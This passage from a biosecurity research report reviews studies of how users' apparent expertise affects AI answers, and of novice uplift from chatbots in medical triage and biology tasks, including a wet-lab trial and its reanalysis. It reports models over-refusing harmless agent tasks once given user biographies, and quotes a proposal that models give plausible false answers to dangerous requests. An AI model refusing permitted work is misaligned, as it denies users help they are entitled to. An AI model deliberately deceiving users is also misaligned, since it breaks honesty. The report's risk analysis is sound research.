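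That figure may overstate how much ordinary advice varies. The researchers chose the medical and legal questions that the models were most uncertain about, where a slight influence can change the answer. Earlier conversations can also differ in subject, not just style. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so their results can't be converted into a change in $q$.

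Sounding authoritative can also lead to worse answers. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone's opinion assertively, and that two small models based on Llama 3 were more easily swayed by opinions attributed to experts. A confident user with a mistaken idea could therefore get a worse answer than a hesitant user who only asks the question.

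### How well models identify their users

A model can't adjust to a user's knowledge without some estimate of it. Kearney and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama 2 in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a user's age, gender and ethnicity from the text of a conversation. But a model wrote those conversations, with instructions to express the user's identity. Finding this information in the model's activity also doesn't show that it changes the answer.

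Even recent models can get estimates of this kind wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models in July 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showing each one three written answers. It documents cases where models attributed text to an author of the wrong age and misjudged how confident they should be. A case study with three answers can't establish how often such mistakes happen.

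Novices can also sound like experts without trying. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), participants took a test with the help of an AI assistant. The novices often copied the wording of the test questions, despite instructions not to, so their messages were longer, contained more jargon and appeared more expert. If the assistant had inferred expertise from those messages, it might have given the novices answers that were too brief and technical.

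The same thing could happen in an uplift trial with written tasks. Participants who paste the task description into the chatbot will sound like the scientist who wrote it, at least in that message. The chatbot should then give them answers nearly as good as it would give the scientist, although they might find those answers hard to use. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had less expert text to copy, so they probably revealed more of their inexperience.

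### Results on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 biography test on 2026 frontier models, so its null result for GPT-4 and its large effect for Claude are equally uncertain guides to current systems.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) compares prompts written at different levels of expertise on a recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The model passed 9 of 40 mathematical tasks with the basic prompt, 9 with a student's prompt, 14 with an engineer's and 22 with an expert's. But the expert's prompt explained how the problem had been constructed and gave a strategy for solving it, while the student's offered only a general direction. So at least part of the gain came from extra information, which a beginner could not supply by changing their vocabulary.

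### From single questions to long projects

These studies mostly measure one answer to one question. In the 2024 study, the models had to choose from a list, so they couldn't give a simpler but correct explanation. Its science questions were also easy for the models. GPT-4 got 96% of them right when it was given no user biography. Small differences in treatment might have larger effects on harder problems, where a model's answer is less certain, but exam results can't show whether they do.

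FABLE tested open-ended requests, but only for writing tasks, and it examined only the first reply. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether less fluent users could catch up by correcting and refining the response, but argue that the extra time and effort would still be a burden. Someone working on a laboratory project for weeks has many chances to ask again, but also gives the model much more text from which to infer who they are. Repeated questions could therefore make up for a poor first answer, or the model could keep giving weaker answers throughout the project.

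A rating of writing quality is also a poor measure of practical success. Clumsy instructions may work, and one error in a necessary detail makes even well-written ones useless. Researchers cannot derive a value of $q$ for correcting a biology trial's result from either a quality score out of 5 or accuracy on medical triage.

### Studies of misuse-relevant tasks

No published study of misuse-relevant tasks in biology or cybersecurity seems to have varied only the user's apparent expertise. Several studies come close, but each changes something else.

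*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models acting as agents harmful and harmless tasks, and varied what the models were told about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% with a biography, and 46.0% with a biography that also disclosed a mental health condition. Most models also refused more of the harmful tasks when given information about the user. The study didn't compare experts with novices, but it shows why a prompt with no biography is a poor control, because adding any biography may increase refusals, whatever it reveals about the user's education.

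Other research on refusals has also not studied expertise. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined how 15 personas affected refusals of harmless requests in 16 small and medium-sized open-weight models. It lists socioeconomic status among the attributes for future studies to add.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts, each labelled with the apparent skill of the person asking. The prompts were separate questions that also differed in topic, detail and practicality, so a difference in refusals between skill levels could reflect what the person asked for rather than how expert they sounded. The researchers recorded only whether a model provided the requested information and did not check whether it was accurate or complete.

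Weidener and colleagues kept the task the same within each set of three prompts and varied the biological risk of the target rather than the user. A similar design could keep the target and the facts the same and vary only the user's voice. Researchers would have to score accuracy and completeness as well as refusals to measure all three kinds of change.

Researchers would also have to test the different voices at the same time. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, only weeks after the first test, three models' refusal rates on high-risk prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. If researchers had tested a novice's voice in the first round and an expert's in the second, they could easily have mistaken a change in safeguards for an effect of expertise.

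## What novices leave out of prompts and miss in answers

A model that treated every user alike would still help some people less than others. A beginner may ask about the wrong thing, leave out a fact the model needs, or act on a bad answer, and sounding like an expert corrects few of these mistakes. The clearest evidence of them comes from a medical trial that recorded how the models performed alone, the answers they gave participants, and what the participants then decided.

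In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants each read one or two of ten medical scenarios as though they were the patient. They then listed the conditions they might have and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

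Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times theirs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. On this task, the chatbots provided no uplift. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

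### Asking the question

One scenario in the trial describes a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Several participants asked the model closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what it was likely to discuss. Putting that question in medical vocabulary would not have broadened it. A doctor would more likely ask which dangerous conditions could cause a headache like this, but asking that requires knowing what a useful answer would cover.

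Next, the participant has to supply the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Writing the prompt in an expert's voice wouldn't supply a symptom the user had left out.

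However, voice and facts can be hard to separate. A doctor might write "thunderclap headache", which means the pain came on suddenly and at full strength. The term helps because it conveys that fact, which a layperson could state in ordinary words if they knew it was important. Similarly, *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) cites recent work suggesting that the information students include in their programming prompts matters more than vocabulary alone.

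People who know their field also leave things out of their prompts. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional software developers' prompts scored an average of 80 out of 100 for clarity, but only 57 for context, 53 for error handling and 51 for stating constraints. A language model gave these scores, so they are approximate, but they suggest that writing clearly and giving complete information are different skills, and that training in a field doesn't guarantee the second.

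The user may also have to choose a model, although the medical trial made that choice for its participants. In *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), students' prompts for a navigation task produced a penalty-free result 18.7% of the time with an ordinary model and 55.7% with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The model may not explain the whole difference, because the students wrote differently for each one. Nearly half of the prompts for the ordinary model spelled out a route the student had planned. A beginner who uses a weak model loses a lot of help that a change of voice won't restore, but one piece of advice from a friend could fix the problem.

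### Using the answer

The chatbots in the medical trial suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions overall. To choose well, they needed to know how each condition fits the symptoms, and an expert voice can't give them that knowledge.

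Some answers were wrong. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The first participant had little reason to suspect a mistake, because the advice would be reasonable for a migraine. Two people in the sample seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

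Similarly, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that people considered low-accuracy answers from GPT-3, a much earlier model, to be as valid as doctors' answers. However, those participants were judging single answers to other people's questions and had no personal stake.

In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who conducted oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, calls it a paradox that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This is a little too strong, since some participants in the medical trial steered the chatbot away from its mistakes, and one apparently held back information to test its suggestions later. Beginners can also notice that two answers conflict without knowing which is right. But they will usually miss an error that is plausible and consistent, however they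 phrase the question.

Asking again can fix a poor answer, provided the person suspects that something is wrong or missing. It can also introduce errors. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with correct suggestions and added incorrect ones after the user gave more details.

Part of the problem therefore lies with the models. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions posed by patients. Depending on the chatbot, they judged 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama 3) of the answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. The study didn't test the same questions in a doctor's words, so we can't tell how much the patients' phrasing contributed to these rates.

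### How much better answers would have helped

The medical trial provides an estimate of how much accuracy was lost before participants saw a good suggestion and how much was lost afterwards. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants used them, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The loss before participants saw a good suggestion was therefore about 26 percentage points. This includes the effects of missing symptoms, inconsistent answers and any drop in answer quality because the user sounded like a layperson.

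At least another 34 points disappeared between the conversation and the participant's final list. Scoring explains some of this, because a chatbot that mentions several conditions has more chances to include a relevant one than a person who lists one or two. The rest comes from how clearly the chatbots presented their suggestions and how people used them.

The formula from earlier in the report gives a rough limit on what better answers could have achieved. Let $q$ be the chance that a relevant condition came up, about 0.686. If nobody named a relevant condition unless the chatbot had mentioned it, then $w = 0$ and $s$ is at most $0.345/0.686$, or about 0.50. Raising $q$ to the models' own level, with $s$ and $w$ unchanged, would add

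$$(0.949 - 0.686) \times 0.50 \approx 0.13$$

That is about 13 of the roughly 60 points lost. If some people named a condition without the chatbot's help, $w$ is above zero and the gain is smaller. Voice could account for only part of the gain, since missing facts also lowered $q$. The main weakness of this estimate is that $s$ might change. A fuller description of the headache could lead the model to put the right condition first and explain why it is urgent, and more people would then act on it.

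Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants but far below the models working alone. The simulated patients had the whole scenario and presumably wrote fluent English, so some help can get lost in a conversation even when the user has all the information and writes fluently.

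The simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones, however, so researchers who want to know how novices will do with a model still have to test novices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one, whereas real people varied. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was also unrelated to that of the real participants. Exam questions weren't a much better guide. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded.

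### A study of long biology tasks

The medical trial used scenarios with common conditions and short conversations. Zhang and colleagues, a team led by the American company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave novices much harder problems and far more time. Their study, published in February 2026, used eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer.

| Task set | Main content | Tasks | Time limit per task |
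|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in pathogen research | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as interpreting papers and figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
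| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions at the limits of expert knowledge | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding for biological problems | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The 57 participants formed two groups. Ten, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI on the coding and long-form tasks, and each typically completed one.

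Participants with AI access could use several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They could also request one detailed report an hour from Gemini's Deep Research feature. Everyone submitted their best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, which gives a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. This is a large gain, but participants with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

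People with AI did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight task sets. On most sets, their scores also improved during the session while scores without AI barely changed, so the extra hours with the models seem to have helped. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people with AI averaged 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone received the key scientific paper for this task, which probably left less for the AI to add.

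Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The exception was the molecular biology test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI gave novices an expert's ability, since the experts might have outscored the novices if they had been given the same time or allowed to use AI.

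The results for six of the eight task sets come from just ten people. Each answered questions both with and without AI, so differences in talent matter less, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

The researchers found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards, but they didn't ask participants about this directly. They had a language model search participants' written notes for signs of difficulty, and counted everyone whose notes showed none. A person who received a vague or incomplete answer without realising it would have had no reason to mention it. The figure suggests that obvious refusals seldom stopped people, but it can't rule out answer degradation.

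Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers to dangerous requests might deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise. That would work only on people who can't spot the errors, so a trial with novices could find low uplift even though a specialist would notice the false answers and look elsewhere.

### Why models alone often beat the people using them

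The models scored much higher than the people using them on some task sets and no higher on others. The table gives the percentage scores that Zhang and colleagues report for four of the task sets.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) |
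| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |

Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the novices' 27.7%. But the novices had used older models, so the difference includes about a year of AI progress as well as any help the novices failed to get or use.

A model working alone receives the full question as an expert wrote it, and the novices had that same text. According to the analysis of their notes, 80.5% of those with AI asked for a direct answer at least once, for example by pasting the question into the chatbot. When they pasted the whole question, the model received all the facts the expert had included, in the expert's wording. Missing context and worse answers to novices are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap on these tests, although the researchers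 didn't report how often people pasted the whole question.

Poor judgement is a more likely cause. Each question in the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests listed several statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the true ones and no others. A person who received the right answer and changed one item would get the question wrong. Most participants with AI (83.1%) tried to check its output, and about half (51.9%) were unsure which model to believe when comparing them. One noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a practical point and did outside research to settle it. This was sensible, but it required time and some ability to follow the sources.

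Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This fits the idea that novices overruled good advice but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't assign people to defer. They may have deferred more on questions where the models gave clearer answers. The participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time.

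Some of the gap may come from participants' choice of model. They spread their messages over several models, and about a third went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing their results with the best model's score assumes that they should have known which one to use. A fairer test would compare each participant's answer with their chosen model's answer to the full question.

The result for Humanity's Last Exam is the opposite, and Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that people can add something on more open-ended tasks. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found some of its questions online, so the true benefit of involving a person may be smaller than the table shows.

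A gap between a model's score and a user's score can therefore have different causes. In the medical trial, people often failed to give the model the facts and then failed to use its good suggestions. In the biology study, the tasks supplied most of the facts, so poor judgement is the most likely cause. A bad actor would have to identify and describe the problem without an expert-written question to paste, so both the novices' and the models' scores on these tests may overstate what a beginner could get from the same models.

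On the other hand, poor judgement can be easy to work around on a written test. If the model is usually right and the user isn't, the user can just copy its answer without writing like an expert or knowing any biology. Copying is riskier in practical work. Scale AI concludes in its own summary of the study that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability.

### How quickly people can learn to prompt

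If prompting skill is quick to learn, a trial with untrained participants will understate what a motivated person could soon achieve. Tran and colleagues tested this with first-year engineering students, most of whom weren't taking a programming course. They randomly assigned each session a 45-minute lesson in either writing prompts or reading code. Before and after the lesson, students had 15 minutes to solve eight small programming problems by prompting a model. Each problem showed only examples of inputs and outputs, so students had no description to copy.

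Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 points after the other lesson. The difference is less than one problem out of eight and wasn't statistically significant. With 58 students (55 according to the paper's abstract) in 15 sessions, the trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one.

The students' confidence rose much more than their scores. Their belief in their ability to prompt a model and judge its output rose by 35.4 points after the prompting lesson and by 21.9 points after the code-reading lesson, although the code-reading group hardly improved at the task. A short course could therefore leave beginners more willing to trust answers they still can't evaluate.

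Larger studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), which studied up to 431 students in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction improved the prompts meant to help students learn. Its rubric graded features such as whether a prompt gave the AI a role, but a prompt can score well on such features and still leave out a fact the model needs.

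Lessons can help novices more at some stages of an exchange than at others. Tran and colleagues gave students a template with blanks for the input, the output and how to get from one to the other. Such a template helps users frame a question, and one person can write it for thousands of others. But users still need to know the relevant facts to fill in the blanks, and the template doesn't help them recognise a wrong answer. Models may do some of what a template does by asking for missing details themselves, as the chatbots in the medical trial sometimes did.

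Most of this research covers less than an hour of teaching. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) randomly assigned novices to practise writing requirements or to follow a standard prompting tutorial, and its training session lasted 40 minutes. Hong and colleagues gave their laboratory participants a four-hour introduction, which is still short compared with the months that a determined person could spend practising. None of these studies followed people for that long, so any estimate of how much they would improve with months of practice is a guess.

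## The 2025 wet-lab trial and the reanalysis of its transcripts

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues followed beginners for eight weeks, longer than any earlier randomized trial of AI help with laboratory work. After a four-hour introduction to language models, 153 participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Of the participants, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without safeguard classifiers.

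The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up exercise in handling liquids and, later, a measurement task. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The table gives success rates for each task.

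| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

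Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is clear evidence of an effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could shift the main result. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

Growing cells was the task where AI came closest to showing a clear benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out people who missed sessions is valid only if their absence was unrelated to whether they had AI. The researchers also tested several tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a positive result by chance more likely.

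### How much the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% of participants finished, which left too few successes to compare the two groups.

The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for the core tasks, which would mean a rise from the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a rise to about 17%.

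To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not originally planned. The model treats AI's effects on the different tasks as related, so the tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on those with few. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

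This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it generalises from five tasks, one of which was a warm-up exercise that most people passed. Hong and colleagues conclude that effects above 2.6 times are unlikely. A modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit, and a doubling is still possible.

In this trial, the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for each step of a longer project, as if the steps were independent. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who assembled the DNA and produced the virus had finished all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been independent, just over 2% of the internet group, or fewer than two people, would have finished all three, but five did. In the AI group, about two would have finished, but four did. These numbers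 are small, but the pattern is the same in both groups. The researchers' model allowed for differences in skill between people, and its estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), no higher than for a single task.

According to METR, the result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' views on biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Seeing the other forecasts could have caused this by itself, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from the trial. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

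### Faster progress through the early steps

Hardly anyone finished, and completion was therefore a crude measure, so Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. If AI only helped people start a task, the AI group's lead could reappear at several later steps. A second model accounted for the order of the steps and gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

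The benefit also varied with the kind of help people needed. When growing cells, they could follow step-by-step instructions from the models. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average than the internet group, and their median number of attempts was three instead of four. For assembling DNA, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. People with AI requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they weren't noticeably quicker to request the correct ones.

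Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is reasonable, since a bad actor might have more than eight weeks. But with more time, the internet group might also catch up, and then AI would mainly have sped up the work.

### What the trial shows about user skill

If the participants lacked the skill to get good help from the models, we might expect those who used AI more, or had more experience with it, to do better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

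Heavier users did somewhat better at growing cells. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have been associated with much better results or somewhat worse ones. Uploading more images made no apparent difference, with an odds ratio of 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill. A skilled user may need only a few prompts, while someone whose cells keep dying may send many. Participants chose how much to use AI, so those who were struggling may have used it more, which could have made heavy use look less helpful than it was.

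About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture could help a model identify what had gone wrong in an experiment. METR's post mentions this as a possible sign that people were slow in learning to use the models well. However, the figure leaves out images sent to Claude, because the researchers couldn't export files from its records. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all AI use, so some of these people may have uploaded images to it.

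The researchers also tested whether AI helped people more if they reported having used it before. The trial was already too small for its main question, and this test needed even more participants. If half of a trial's participants report having used AI before, the difference between AI's effects on the two halves has about twice the statistical error of the overall effect, so measuring it equally well takes about four times as many people.

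Prior experience with AI did not detectably change how much AI helped. The estimate leaned towards AI helping experienced users *less*, with its odds ratio for growing cells multiplied by 0.57 (interval 0.28 to 1.16) for each extra standard deviation of experience. This doesn't rule out a modest advantage for experienced users, but it is mild evidence against a very large one. The measure of experience was rough because participants rated themselves and had all already taken the same four-hour course.

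A more serious limitation is that all these tests covered only growing cells, the one core task with enough successes to analyse. Participants had little difficulty getting useful instructions for that task. Assembling DNA depended much more on giving the model the right information and catching its mistakes, so prompting skill might have mattered a lot there without affecting the results of these tests.

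We can therefore learn little from the trial about how much better a skilled user would have done. Heavier use of the models brought no benefit, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that effective use may require more prompting expertise than the participants had. That's possible, but we would see the same result if better prompting would have gotten little more out of the models.

### Two explanations for the gap with benchmarks

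Biology benchmarks had led many people to expect a larger effect. Hong and colleagues give two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that benchmarks overstate what models can do for untrained people, who often can't frame questions or judge answers as an expert would. Some laboratory skills are also hard to explain in text, such as keeping a sample clean or recognising healthy cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work.

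The other explanation is that the participants didn't get the best out of the models, so the trial understated what more proficient novices could achieve. METR adds that other companies might spend months building tools on top of a model to make it more useful.

Both explanations could be true, and Hong and colleagues say that separating them is a major challenge for future studies. They have different consequences for a bad actor. In the report's formula, better prompting raises $q$, the chance that the advice is right, while better field knowledge or manual skill mainly raises $s$, the chance of success given right advice. A person with a well-made prompting tool but no laboratory experience would overcome only the prompting problem.

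Neither explanation requires the models to have given participants worse answers for sounding inexperienced. The trial couldn't test for that, because participants wrote in their own way without repeating any question in a different voice.

Participants' opinions of AI don't settle the matter either. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the change reflects the models' limitations and not just the difficulty of the tasks. But people who got poor answers because they asked poor questions would also be disappointed with the model.

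### A recount from the notebooks

The AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks provide more direct evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went through them to find out where people had failed, and published their reanalysis of the trial on 6 November 2026.

The researchers looked closely at one part of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and decide how to join them before starting work at the bench. Participants could do all of this on a computer, and the researchers expected a model to give correct advice if it had enough context. A wrong choice made success in the laboratory impossible, however skilfully someone carried out the work.

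This step had looked easy in the original analysis. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. That made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore went by what each person had used in their last attempt. Only 33 of the 60 had used the right pieces, and four of those had joined them by the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded.

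| Count | Right choice | Success after right choice | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 56 of 60 (93%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Recount, including method | 29 of 60 (48%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Overall success is the same in both rows, but the explanation changes. In the recount, about half of the participants were bound to fail before their bench skills could matter, and the other half succeeded in the laboratory about twice as often as the original figures implied.

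If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, including the 17 people who never requested materials, compared with 18% of the internet group. AI would then have raised success at this task by 14 percentage points, whereas in the trial the AI group's success rate was about 3 points lower than the internet group's.

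This is best read as an upper bound, because the 29 people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest. Choosing correctly took care and some ability to follow the problem, which also help in the laboratory. Elsewhere in the trial, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully, and the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

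If the other 31 people had succeeded at half the 41% rate, or about 21%, there would have been roughly 18 successes in total, or 24% of the AI group. That is only 6 points above the internet group. The 41% could be too low, because some people may have found the right combination near the end of the eight weeks, with little time left to make it work. Good advice in the first week would have given them more chances.

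The recount shows which choices people made, but some of them could have received good advice and ignored it. The conversations are better evidence of what the models advised, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that this advice was often incorrect. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such mistakes are a particular problem for beginners, who may not learn that a choice was wrong until the experiment fails, and even then may blame their own technique.

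The internet group had to make the same choice, so a recount of the AI group alone can't show how much bad advice reduced uplift. If people without AI chose wrongly just as often, the models would have neither improved nor worsened the choice. The recount does show that poor manual skill doesn't fully explain the trial's low success rate.

### Weak prompts and older models

Rodriguez and colleagues also conclude that the mid-2025 models were much less robust to low-quality prompts than 2026 models, and that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They think future trials with better models could find more uplift.

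If a model gives good advice only when someone asks well, a trial with beginners will find less uplift than the same trial with skilled users. The gap should be smaller for a model that also answers vague or incomplete questions well. Part of the trial's low result may therefore reflect a mismatch between how its participants asked questions and how the models of that summer needed to be asked. Newer models may have reduced that mismatch, even if users haven't learned to write better prompts.

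But a low-quality prompt may lack information the model needs, as well as sounding inexpert. A participant who asked which pieces to use without saying what the finished product should be would probably get a poor answer however expert they sounded. So the reanalysis does not show that the models gave participants worse answers because they judged them to be novices. Answer degradation could still have contributed, because people who leave out facts often sound inexperienced too. We can't say how much of the loss a bad actor could have avoided by sounding like an expert until someone tests a model on questions like the participants' own, worded to sound more or less expert.

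Greater uplift from newer models is still a prediction. Better advice removes one obstacle, but people must still follow it and do the practical work. The trial contains little evidence on newer models because GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end, when many had already spent weeks on their chosen approach.

### How hard the hands-on work is

The main rival explanation for the trial's result is that AI can't supply tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that AI has only made them quicker to find. The hard part is carrying them out. A written protocol may tell someone to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample and the equipment, and experienced workers judge this by feel.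 Biologists learn this by failing repeatedly under a mentor, much as surgeons and plumbers do.

Olvera also describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what its members believed was anthrax from a rooftop, but nobody was harmed. The members had made several practical mistakes that people experienced in that particular work might have caught.

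This shows that money and scientific training don't guarantee success. Its implications for AI are less clear. Some of the mistakes came from not knowing what to check, and a model could in principle have supplied that knowledge, but people who don't realise that something needs checking may never ask.

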